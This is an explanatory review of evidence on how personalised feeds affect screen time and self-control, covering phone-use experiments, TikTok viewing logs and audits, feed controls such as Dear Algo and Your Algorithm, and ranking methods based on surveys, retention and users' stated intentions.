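The bonus showed that people used the six apps out of habit. It cut use by 39% while the payments lasted. In the three weeks after they stopped, people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less. People seem to have known about their habit without acting on that knowledge. They had predicted on a survey that the effect would last, but when they learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, they hardly cut down, although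 doing so would have made the money easier to earn.

How people used the time limits showed a self-control problem. At some point, 89% of people set a limit strict enough to affect them. Had they kept to these limits, they would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day, but they cut it by only 22, mainly because they gave themselves extra time. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks, although about 42% would have given up nothing. People without limits also kept underestimating their future use, but only by about 6 minutes a day.

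To combine these results, the researchers built a model. A person has a stock of habit, s, and uses the apps for an amount x in each three-week period. The stock in the next period is:

**s′ = ρ(s + x)**

Here ρ is the fraction of the habit that survives from one period to the next, estimated at about 0.3. The larger the stock, the more the person wants to use the apps. Temptation affects people only at the moment of use, when they act as if each hour were worth more to them than they had thought beforehand. Comparing the treatments gives an estimate of how much more. In its first three weeks, the limit cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, a little under half of what a payment of $2.50 an hour achieved. Temptation therefore has about the same effect as a payment of $1.09 for every hour of use.

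Habit then magnifies the effect. From the way the bonus wore off, the model implies that one extra minute a day in one period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn. Adding up all the rounds gives:

**long-run effect of temptation = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day**

On average, self-control problems account for an estimated 31% of the 153 minutes a day that people spent on the six apps, but the effect varies widely between people. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

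The 22 minutes were measured in the experiment, but the 48 depend on the model. The model predicts that the limit's effect will grow as people's habits weaken, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If the limits removed only part of it, the true share would be higher, and most of their alternative calculations gave larger figures.

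The participants were volunteers, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted, which probably made the limits more effective than a setting they had to find in a menu. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more. It also came before the large growth in short video and did not include TikTok. Its 31% figure could therefore be too low for the learner's app, but nobody can tell from this experiment.

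The 31% includes time people spent using web browsers, reading messages from friends and checking notifications, so it does not measure the effect of personalisation either.

There is also reason to doubt that people lost anything they valued highly. The researchers estimate that the overuse cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, for about eight and a half hours, or roughly 54 cents an hour. The figure would probably be higher if the learner had been giving up hours of Spanish that she badly wanted. But the estimate depends on how people respond to small payments now, and people may undervalue goals with distant rewards when deciding how to spend an ordinary evening. Allcott and colleagues also warn that they couldn't measure how the effects build up over time.

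The word "addiction" can also overstate the experiment's results. Gunschera (2026) tested whether TikTok fits a theory of drug addiction in which people come to want something much more than they like it. In two experiments, with 95 and 235 people, participants did not want TikTok more than Netflix, and those who described themselves as addicted to TikTok did not want it more than the others did. The gap between wanting and liking arose because people liked TikTok less, and it was unrelated to how addicted they said they were. Someone can have trouble stopping, as many of the participants with limits did, without the kind of craving the theory describes.

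### Years of viewing logs

TikTok viewing records span months or years, much longer than any of these experiments. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, analysed 9.2 million video views from 347 people, the same number of donors as in Vombatkere and colleagues' study. Average daily time on the app doubled after 80 days. The Washington Post found something similar with 800 American users, according to Gallagher's summary in *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (2025). Light users watched for 32 minutes a day at first, 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours throughout. About 90% of what people viewed came from the algorithm's suggestions rather than from accounts they followed, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok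 Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

These figures could look much the same even if the feed were not learning its users and drawing them in. People who try a new app and dislike it leave early, and they are less likely to donate a long history. Those who remain may watch more because they are learning how the app works or because their friends have joined. If the Post classed people as light users because they watched little at the start, some of them would have watched more later anyway, because their first week was unusually quiet. None of the donors had an unpersonalised feed for comparison.

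In the logs, the share of videos that people finished stayed at about 45% as their daily time on TikTok rose. If TikTok had kept getting better at matching videos to people, that share should have grown, so this is evidence against better matching as the reason for the extra time. (Roesner, who worked on the study, gave UW News a figure of 55%, but in the paper that is the share people did not finish.) Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok may prioritise time and likes over finished videos. The figures could also reflect a growing habit or people becoming harder to please.

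Long hours are also weak evidence that a person has lost control. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' logs with their survey answers and found that logs alone were a poor way to identify people likely to be addicted. A log records that the learner watched for 71 minutes, but not whether she had meant to watch for 70 or for 10.

### How far the experiments support the chain

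Experiments provide fairly good evidence that personalised feeds increase the time people spend on a service. The studies of TikTok, Douyin, Facebook and Instagram have different flaws, but all those that measured use found that people spent less time without the usual feed. The size of the effect is much less certain, because none of the studies removed only personalisation for a long period. There is also good evidence that people would, on reflection, want to spend less time on their phones in general, since so many set limits without being paid to. The evidence is weaker for the extra time that personalisation causes, because the TikTok users who gained control also lost enjoyment, and nobody asked them months later which they would rather have.

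The evidence is weakest on whether the extra time comes at the expense of people's stated goals. The Douyin users' ratings of their own efficiency and the phone users' reports of less procrastination both suggest that it does, but neither study recorded people's goals beforehand and then checked whether they met them. Researchers could do this by asking people in January what they want to do with their evenings, randomly turning personalisation off for half of them, and checking in June how much they had done, for example how many Spanish lessons they had completed.

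In *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, Gong (2025) registered a plan for a trial with about 900 Chinese undergraduates in the four weeks before their final exams. It would compare the grades of students who turn recommendations off, accept a time limit, do both or do neither. If students with recommendations off get better grades than those who do neither, while spending just as long on their apps, the content of the feed must matter as well as the time it takes.

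## Buttons, topic settings and written requests

Turning personalisation off reduced TikTok users' enjoyment. The Spanish learner could instead keep her personalised feed and tell the app what she wants from it. Large services now offer several ways to do this. Depending on the app, she can press "Not interested" on a clip, filter out words, turn topics up or down, reset her recommendations, or write a request in a sentence.

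### What each control changes

Pressing "Not interested" on a video lowers the ranking scores of similar ones. This suits someone who has lost interest in a topic, but the learner still likes football and only wants less of it on weeknights, which they can't specify with the button. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words.

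Keyword filters remove videos instead of lowering their scores. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) explains that they restrict any video containing a word on the user's list. A newer version uses AI to catch synonyms and shows the user which words it has added. A filter on "football" could also remove a lesson that teaches Spanish through match commentary.

The same announcement introduced Manage Topics, which lets people adjust how often they see content on more than ten broad topics, including travel, nature and sports. TikTok says the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". The learner could choose to see sports less often, but a list this short may not include languages.

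A reset clears what the system has inferred. Fortune (2024) reported that a reset Instagram was testing would clear people's recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed without deleting their data. Trattner points out that the system then starts personalising again based on what the person does next. If the learner spends her first evenings after a reset watching football, she will probably get much the same feed as before.

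Meta's newest control, Your Algorithm, shows people the topics the system infers they are interested in and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced it for Reels, and Instagram later extended it to Explore and the main feed. Instagram fills in the list from the person's activity, according to Social Media Today, so the learner might find football on it and have to add Spanish herself.

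In a June 2026 post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains that this became possible because language models can now name what a cluster of posts with similar vectors has in common. The names are sometimes wrong. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that when a reporter added snowboarding to the list, the first clip labelled "snowboarding" showed freestyle skiing.

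Meta brought Your Algorithm to Facebook in October 2026. The feature lets people describe in a sentence what they want, and Meta promises that recommendations will adapt "within the same session" (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make a similar request by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", followed by what they want more or less of (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, Meta, 2026). The request changes their feed for three days. Anyone who reposts it gets the same change, so the learner could repost a request from somebody further along in Spanish.

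### Testing "Not interested" on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested what happens on TikTok when a user no longer wants to see a topic. They ran automated accounts in the mobile app on simulated Android phones. To clone an account, they recorded the data it sent to TikTok while playing videos, altered the data so that it seemed to come from a new account, and sent it again. In a trial run, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than new accounts did. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same history and compare the effects of different behaviour.

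The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, in three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. A language model classified the videos as on or off topic. Cooking and betting videos each made up 44.5% of the feeds of accounts that watched them, and fitness videos made up 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking, 1.5% about fitness and 1.5% about betting.

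In the second phase, some clones skipped every video. Others watched the videos on their topic and then marked each one "Not interested". A first test, on cooking alone, also included clones that kept watching. Cooking made up 30.5% of the videos for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. Since these accounts had watched the cooking videos before rejecting them, pressing the button apparently had more effect than watching.

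The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. In the other five, they found no significant difference.

In the third phase, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic, while their twins kept skipping or rejecting them. The researchers called it a relapse if the account that resumed watching was shown significantly more of the topic than its twin.

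| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Accounts that used "Not interested" therefore relapsed less often than those that skipped videos, but a third of them still relapsed. These counts leave out smaller returns of a topic because the researchers used a strict statistical test. If one twin saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other had to see about 25 for the difference to count. An account also has to be shown some videos on a topic before it can start watching them again. Betting videos are rare on TikTok, which might explain why fewer of the betting accounts relapsed.

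A feed's return to an old topic isn't necessarily a fault. A user who had rediscovered cooking would also start watching every cooking video again, and would want the feed to respond.

Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. Their accounts only watched, skipped and pressed one button, whereas people also like, comment and follow. The accounts rejected their topic more persistently than most people would and didn't take up a new interest that might have displaced it. TikTok can also change its system at any time. Some users complain that "Not interested" doesn't work, and the researchers note that a reduction can be statistically significant and still disappoint the person who asked for it.

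The audit also tested only the removal of a topic. If the learner removed football this way, bread recipes could replace it as easily as Spanish could.

### From a sentence to a list of posts

In a written request, a user can ask for something specific to be added. For example, the learner might write on Threads, "Show me more Spanish lessons for beginners, but less football." *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's software handles such requests.

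1. A language model splits the sentence into separate wishes and marks each as positive or negative. Spanish lessons and beginners are positive, and football is negative.
2. The software matches each wish to a tag from a fixed vocabulary that Meta uses to describe posts. This prevents the language model from inventing a category that no post belongs to.
3. The software combines the tags into a retrieval plan, which is a logical formula that a search system can run. Here the plan is: Spanish lessons AND beginner AND NOT football.
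4. The search system finds posts that fit the plan. A language model may check and reorder them before they go into the ordinary ranking process with the other candidates.

Interpreting the sentence takes the most computation, so the software does it once and saves the plan. It can then rerun the plan as people publish new posts.

This process loses some of the request's meaning. The learner asked for less football, but "NOT football" excludes it entirely. The paper's own example treats a request for "fewer score spoilers" the same way. But if the exclusion applies only to posts that this plan retrieves, she could still get plenty of football from the feed's other sources. A request to help her stop at eleven would probably fail at the second step, because the tags describe features of posts, such as topic, language and location.

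*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi et al., 2026) describes another Meta system that also changes how posts are scored. It keeps a written profile of what each user has said they like and dislike. When a user adds a preference, a language model merges it into the profile and removes duplicates and contradictions. The system also searches in the background for posts about new interests and adds some of these posts to the candidates.

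A smaller language model then scores how well each candidate fits the profile, giving negative scores to posts the user has said they don't want. The system removes any post whose fit is below a set threshold. It ranks the rest by combining their fit with the usual prediction of engagement:

**final score = α × fit with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement**

Suppose a Spanish lesson has a fit of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.3, while a football clip has a fit of −0.4 and a predicted engagement of 0.5. If α is 0.1, the clip ranks first, by 0.41 to 0.36. If α is 0.3, the lesson ranks first, by 0.48 to 0.23. The order switches when α is about 0.13. If the threshold for removal were −0.3, the system would remove the clip at any value of α.

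This formula has a term for the learner's request, which the ordinary ranking score lacked. Meta still decides how much the request counts, and the paper doesn't give the values of α or the threshold.

### What Meta's tests measured

In most of the Dear Algo evaluation, a language model judges whether the retrieved posts fit the request. To check its judgements, the researchers had people rate 296 pairs of requests and posts. The model had rated 89 of the posts relevant. People rated 84 of those relevant and the other five partly relevant. But the model missed 92 of the 176 posts that people rated relevant. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases in the sample, and two people gave the same rating only about 68% of the time.

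The researchers then compared different versions of the system on 72 requests. With 20 places to fill, the full system found an average of 7.7 posts that the judge scored highly, while a version that searched with the user's original wording found 5.6. In a randomised comparison on live requests, having a language model check the posts reduced the share of irrelevant ones from 4.8% to 2.8%. These are useful improvements in finding the right posts, but they don't show whether people felt that their request had worked.

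The paper also reports that people used Threads more after making a request. People who wrote a public request had 6.4% more sessions in the following week than in the week before. The increase was 4.2% for those who reposted someone else's request and 8.6% for those who made a private one. This part of the study was observational and had no control group. Someone may ask for more basketball because the playoffs have started, and would have opened Threads more often anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such problems and propose a better test, in which Meta would randomly decide whether a saved request takes effect and then measure whether people got what they asked for.

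Even if requests did cause the increase, some of the extra time on Threads could come out of the learner's Spanish practice.

For Shape Your Feed, the researchers first tested the model that scores how well posts fit a profile. The model found 79% of the matching posts, or 75% in a separate test that used human ratings. Its overall accuracy was 98.85%, but that figure is less informative because few of the test posts were matches. The published figures imply that only about 3% matched what users had asked for, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right about 97% of the time.

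They also found that Meta's ordinary predictions barely reflected what people had said they wanted. The predicted probability of pressing "Show less" was almost the same for posts that matched a user's stated preferences as for posts that didn't (0.208 and 0.199 at the 90th percentile). Predictions for "Show more" differed somewhat more, at 0.289 and 0.212.

The system's live test was randomised and ran for several months among adults in the United States and Canada. It covered only one kind of input, in which a language model offered people specific reasons to tap, such as a sub-topic or a style, when they gave feedback on a post. The control group had the usual ranking and fixed reasons such as "spam". People with the full system dismissed 1.70% fewer posts than the control group and disliked 2.74% fewer, and a measure of whether they took up new interests rose by 0.16%. Showing the new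 reasons without changing the ranking had no significant effect on any of these measures, so the improvement came from acting on the feedback.

These effects are small, but they may be averages that include many people who never tapped a reason. If so, those who did could have benefited much more. The test provides good evidence that one-tap feedback can reduce unwanted posts, but no evidence about typed or spoken requests, which the system also accepts.

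### When a request and later behaviour conflict

Suppose the learner asks on Monday for less football, then watches a football clip to the end on Wednesday. The app has to determine how much the clip should count against the request.

One option is to treat the request as one more signal. In the earlier ranking example, the football clip scored 2.5 and the lesson 1.9. Suppose her request takes 1 point off football, lowering it to 1.5, and each clip she finishes adds back 0.25. Football rises to 1.75 after Wednesday's clip and to 2.0 after the next one, so it ranks above the lesson again, although she never withdrew her request and may not know it has stopped working.

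Meta seems to do something like this, since Trattner notes that it combines people's instructions with its existing signals. Later behaviour can also reinforce a request. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that if people engage with lots of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them such posts. That would help the learner if she watched the lessons, but if she watched football clips, the algorithm could learn to keep showing her those. The TikTok audit can't show how much a single clip matters, because its relapsing accounts watched every video on their topic.

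Trattner proposes treating some requests as rules with a set scope and duration. People could choose to see a topic less often, pause it for a month, or exclude it until further notice. A pause or exclusion would last for the stated time unless the user deliberately changed it. If the learner paused football for 30 days, Wednesday's clip would not end the pause. The rule would apply only to recommendations, so she could still search for a match or see posts from a club she follows. The app would also have to tell her what it would show instead. EU law already requires platforms to explain how users can influence their recommendations, but Trattner wants the effects of an instruction to be much more definite.

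| | Request as one more signal | Request as a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| She watches one clip by accident | The request loses some of its force | Nothing changes |
| She really wants football again | The feed gradually adapts | She has to end the pause or wait |
| The app mislabels a lesson as football | Watching similar lessons may correct it | The lesson stays hidden until she notices |
| The 30 days end | Nothing in particular happens | The app can ask whether to renew the pause |

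The main argument for adapting is that people change their minds and often don't update their settings. If the learner's team reaches a final and she searches for ten clips over a weekend, a feed that hid football for another three weeks would probably annoy her. A rule also makes labelling errors more harmful. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect, and suggests that the app explain how it interpreted a request and let the user correct it.

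But one clip is weak evidence that she changed her mind, especially if autoplay started it. She made the request because she expected to watch football when she was tired. If the app counts Wednesday's viewing against the request, it may drop the request because of the same habit she wanted help with.

Trattner would let softer "show less" requests adapt to behaviour, provided that the app makes this clear, and would keep the firm rule for pauses and removals. This seems sensible because it lets the learner decide in advance whether a few clips should count. If she searched for football during a pause, the app could ask whether she wanted to end it early. A company could test such rules by checking whether paused topics return before the agreed date.

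### How many people use the controls

None of these controls helps someone who never uses them. Kaplan and colleagues say people rarely adopt such features because they are hard to use or don't work well, citing studies from 2021 and 2022, some of them about controls over advertising. On TikTok, people have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not interested". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited share of users, which they don't quantify, volunteer feedback, and that the others will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

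The published counts are hard to interpret. The Dear Algo study included 40,376 people who wrote a public request, 47,412 who reposted one and 43,608 who made a private one, but it doesn't report how many people had the feature and ignored it. TikTok said in 2025 that people had filtered more than 200 million words with its keyword filters. If that figure counts words on people's lists, which were limited to 100 words each at the time, it could represent as few as 2 million people with full lists, or many more with only a word or two each.

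Companies are trying to make the controls easier to find. Meta has added its new controls to the menu on every Facebook post. Mosseri has shown prototypes that would let people open Your Algorithm by pulling down on the feed or swiping up on a reel, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Better options may also help a little. In the Shape Your Feed test, when reasons written by the language model appeared beside the fixed ones, people chose the model's reasons 76% of the time, but adding them raised clicks on the interface by only about 3%.

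People also need to keep using controls whose effects expire. At launch, a Dear Algo request lasted three days, so the learner would have needed about 60 requests to keep asking for Spanish from January to June. Wang and colleagues report that requests lasted seven days by July 2026, which would reduce the number to 26. She could stop sooner if the main algorithm learned from the lessons she watched, but it would also learn from whatever she watched on evenings when she was too tired for Spanish.

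## Ranking for what users say they want

Written requests expire, and the Spanish learner has to remember to renew hers. A company could instead give her goal a permanent place in the ranking score. In the earlier example, a football clip beat a Spanish lesson by 2.5 to 1.9 because the formula counted only minutes watched, likes and shares. The company could add a prediction of what she will say about each video later, for instance the next morning:

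**new score = old score + w × probability that she says the video served her goal**

Suppose this probability is 0.6 for the lesson and 0.1 for the clip. The weight w sets how much the prediction counts.

| Weight, w | Spanish lesson | Football clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The lesson ranks first once w exceeds 1.2, but the company also has to consider the rest of the feed. Suppose, as before, that her clips score between 2.2 and 2.6 without the new term and her lessons between 1.6 and 1.9. If every lesson has a probability of 0.6 and every clip 0.1, a weight below 0.6 leaves all the clips ahead of all the lessons, a weight above 2 puts all the lessons first, and only weights in between mix the two. The learner still likes football, so a feed that opened with forty lessons might send her to another app.

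### Predicting survey answers

To get probabilities like these, a company can survey some users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does this. After someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, the app may show a small panel with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain".

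The panel appears on about 0.5% of views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of panels, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. At those rates, someone who watched 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days.

The survey answers are so few that the behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore train a small additional model on the answers alone to predict which of two videos a person would find more satisfying. They then train the main model to order videos in closer agreement with those predictions. Only the main model's score ranks the videos, so the survey affects the feed through training and has no separate term in the formula.

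Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model with a similar purpose. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the model learns from randomly chosen users' answers, on a five-point scale, to the question "How well does this video match your interests?" It generalises from these few answers by using the system's existing predictions of behaviour as inputs (Meta, 2026). Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's measure, the match between recommendations and people's true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

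The learner could truthfully give a good free kick top marks on both questions. Neither question is about her goals, and a model trained on other people's answers can't detect whether she has a goal that a Spanish lesson would serve. The company would have to ask her what her goals are and give the model her answer as an input.

Predicted survey answers may also be too weak to change the ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, compared their experience. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predicted answers typically correlated with the real ones at about 0.2.

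A model that weak tends to give similar predictions for everything. If it predicted 0.4 for the lesson and 0.3 for the clip, the clip would score 3.1 and the lesson 2.7 at w = 2, and the lesson would rank first only if w were greater than 6.

The wording of a question also affects how people answer. Workshop participants had found that people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" They also said that people rarely give ratings below four out of five. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" does little to distinguish a decent post from an excellent one, because people can say yes to both.

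Li and colleagues tested their system for seven days in two parts of the platform, on 5.1% of the traffic. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, and "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose, by 0.56% and 0.46%, which the researchers count as a benefit.

The researchers checked the questionnaire's validity by confirming that people showed more positive behaviour on videos they called satisfying, which suggests they weren't answering at random. But a survey is most useful where its answers differ from behaviour, such as when someone watches a clip to the end and regrets it.

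### Quality ratings and long-term use

A quality rating scores an item regardless of who is watching. Paid raters may assign it, or a model trained on their labels may predict it for new items. The company then adds the rating to the ranking score or uses it to rank low-rated items lower. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

The strongest evidence for quality ratings concerns their long-term effects, which can reverse the short-term ones. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more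 posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Some companies therefore rank for retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that combines two predictions: the chance that a person who sees a podcast, album or playlist will briefly try it, and the number of days in the next 60 on which they will return to it. In a simple version that multiplies the two, a show with a 20% chance of being tried and three expected return days scores 0.6. A show with a 5% chance and 20 expected days scores 1.0, so it ranks higher.

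*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu et al., 2024) describes a system that learns how to combine short-term predictions to increase long-term satisfaction, so engineers don't have to set every weight by hand. Learning such weights is hard. Cunningham and colleagues say experiments must be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use cover many more combinations, but they mix the effects of ranking with differences between users.

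Ranking systems can also combine surveys with retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) uses survey answers about individual items to predict whether people will return, and adjusts scores in the final ranking stage. In large experiments, this raised engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a test on 10% of Kuaishou's search traffic, in which a system that took satisfaction into account replaced one that optimised engagement. People reworded their searches less often, and the advantage in retention kept growing over the 60 days of the test.

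Retention is a better guide than a single evening's watch time, but it still doesn't measure goals. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, using an app in one period made people use it more in the next. If the learner opens her app every night out of habit, a retention model will attribute her return to the football.

### Inferring value from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate habit from value using the timing of users' visits. It builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. Its central assumption is that a session that leaves a person wanting more makes them more likely to return soon, but this effect fades quickly, while a valuable session has a weaker effect that lasts longer.

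The data consist of when a user opened the app and what the feed contained each time. The model predicts the rate at which the user will return:

**rate of return = μ + sum over past sessions of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t))**

Here μ is the user's ordinary rate of opening the app and t is the time since each past session. A session directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through value. The impulse effect decays at rate β₁, and the value effect decays at the slower rate β₂.

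Suppose a football session has only the fast effect and a Spanish session only the slow one, and each triggers 0.3 further visits on average. The researchers' simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. With those values and time measured in days, the sessions raise the learner's rate of return as follows.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after football | Extra visits per day after Spanish |
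|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 12 hours | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 days | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The two sessions differ in their timing, but both add 0.3 in the end, so a company that counted only return visits would value them equally.

To use this, the software represents each session by the average of its items' vectors. It then finds two vectors for the user, one for moreishness and one for value, that make the observed visit times most likely. It multiplies the value vector by each item's vector, as in collaborative filtering, and ranks items by the result instead of the usual weighted sum of predicted behaviours.

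Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough data will reveal both vectors. In their simulations, ranking by the estimated value vector gave the user the highest possible utility. Ranking by the sum of the two vectors, a proxy for engagement, gave almost half as much utility when what was moreish conflicted even slightly with what was valuable.

The tests of the method used simulated users, not real people. When both effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of the two vectors were very poor, so the method could count a months-long football habit as value. The proof also assumes that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, whereas real feeds learn from every visit. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take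 about 280 years to produce that many sessions, although a company could pool the records of people who behave alike.

Even with perfect estimates, a recommendation of lasting value to a person may not bring her back to the app. A video that persuaded the learner to join a Spanish class on Tuesday evenings would serve her goal very well, but she might then open the app less.

### Podcasts matched to stated intentions

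In *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019) tested a much simpler approach, which is to ask people what they want when they join. They recruited 105 students in New York City to use a podcast app for four weeks, and 99 finished.

At sign-up, all the students chose up to eight general topics they wanted to listen to, and could add narrower ones. They then subscribed to as many as ten podcasts from a ranked list. For half the students, roughly, the list put the most popular podcasts first. For the others, it ranked each podcast by this score:

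**score = number of its topics that the student chose + 1 if its main topic is among them**

If the learner had chosen "Education" and "Language Courses", a Spanish podcast listed under both, with Education as its main topic, would score 3. A football podcast listed only under sport would score 0.

The researchers also varied the app's home feed, independently of the sign-up list. One version showed new episodes only from podcasts the student subscribed to. The other added episodes from five more podcasts chosen by collaborative filtering.

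Students who saw the list based on their intentions chose subscriptions that matched their topics 72.1% more closely at sign-up. Over the following four weeks, their subscriptions matched 36.5% more closely and their listening 24.9% more closely. A single question at sign-up therefore influenced listening for weeks, probably in part because a podcast subscription stays in place until someone cancels it, whereas a video feed keeps adjusting to every clip.

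The total time students spent listening, about four and a half hours on average, did not differ significantly between the groups. A company that looked only at that total would have missed the change. But the similar totals are weak evidence that serving people's intentions does not reduce use, because the researchers paid a $20 bonus to anyone who used the app at least five days a week.

Adding the five other podcasts raised satisfaction among students who had started from their intentions but lowered it among those who had started from the popular list. Collaborative filtering builds on existing subscriptions, so it may have added more of whatever the first list had led students to choose. The learner might welcome more personalisation if it began with Spanish.

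The topics recorded what students wanted to hear, and nobody checked whether those who chose language courses learned any more of a language.

### Articles people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared what people felt like reading with what they wished they would read. In a first study, 898 people rated how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of a set of news article posts. The researchers trained separate models to predict the two ratings for ten articles from a person's reactions to 42 others.

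The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. After reacting to the 42 posts, each received one article recommendation, chosen to match their predicted actual preferences, to match their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models would have picked different articles. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

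| Result | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

This is good evidence that software can predict people's ideals as well as their impulses, and that people care about the difference. The models were fairly crude. In the first study, their top-ranked article was among the person's own top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance.

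The researchers had everyone read the recommended article, even those who had declined it, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from willing readers. The main benefits didn't depend on whether people had chosen to read it. On a real feed, though, someone who scrolls past the finance tips gets nothing from them, so the lower click rate would reduce the benefit. The experiment also covered only one article, and people who say their time was well spent on it may feel differently after a month of similar articles.

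### Ratings and clicks on MovieLens

A longer experiment found less difference in satisfaction. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 1,508 users of MovieLens, a film information site, among six recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender ranked films by the star rating it predicted the user would give. Another ranked them by the chance that the user would take a positive action, such as clicking on a film, adding it to a wishlist or rating it highly.

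People used the action-based recommender more. They viewed its front page 13.1 times on average, compared with 9.6 for the rating-based one, and viewed 72.6 pages of further suggestions, compared with 41.8. But they also gave a low rating or pressed "not interested" more often, on 5.2% of front-page views compared with 2.0%. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly, at 3.03 with the action-based recommender and 2.89 with the rating-based one.

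So engagement rose a lot but satisfaction did not clearly rise, though the survey had only about 60 responses per question for each recommender and could have missed a modest difference. Across the experiment, people who browsed more pages of suggestions tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for a good film. A recommender that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions kept the extra front-page views without significantly increasing the number of pages people browsed.

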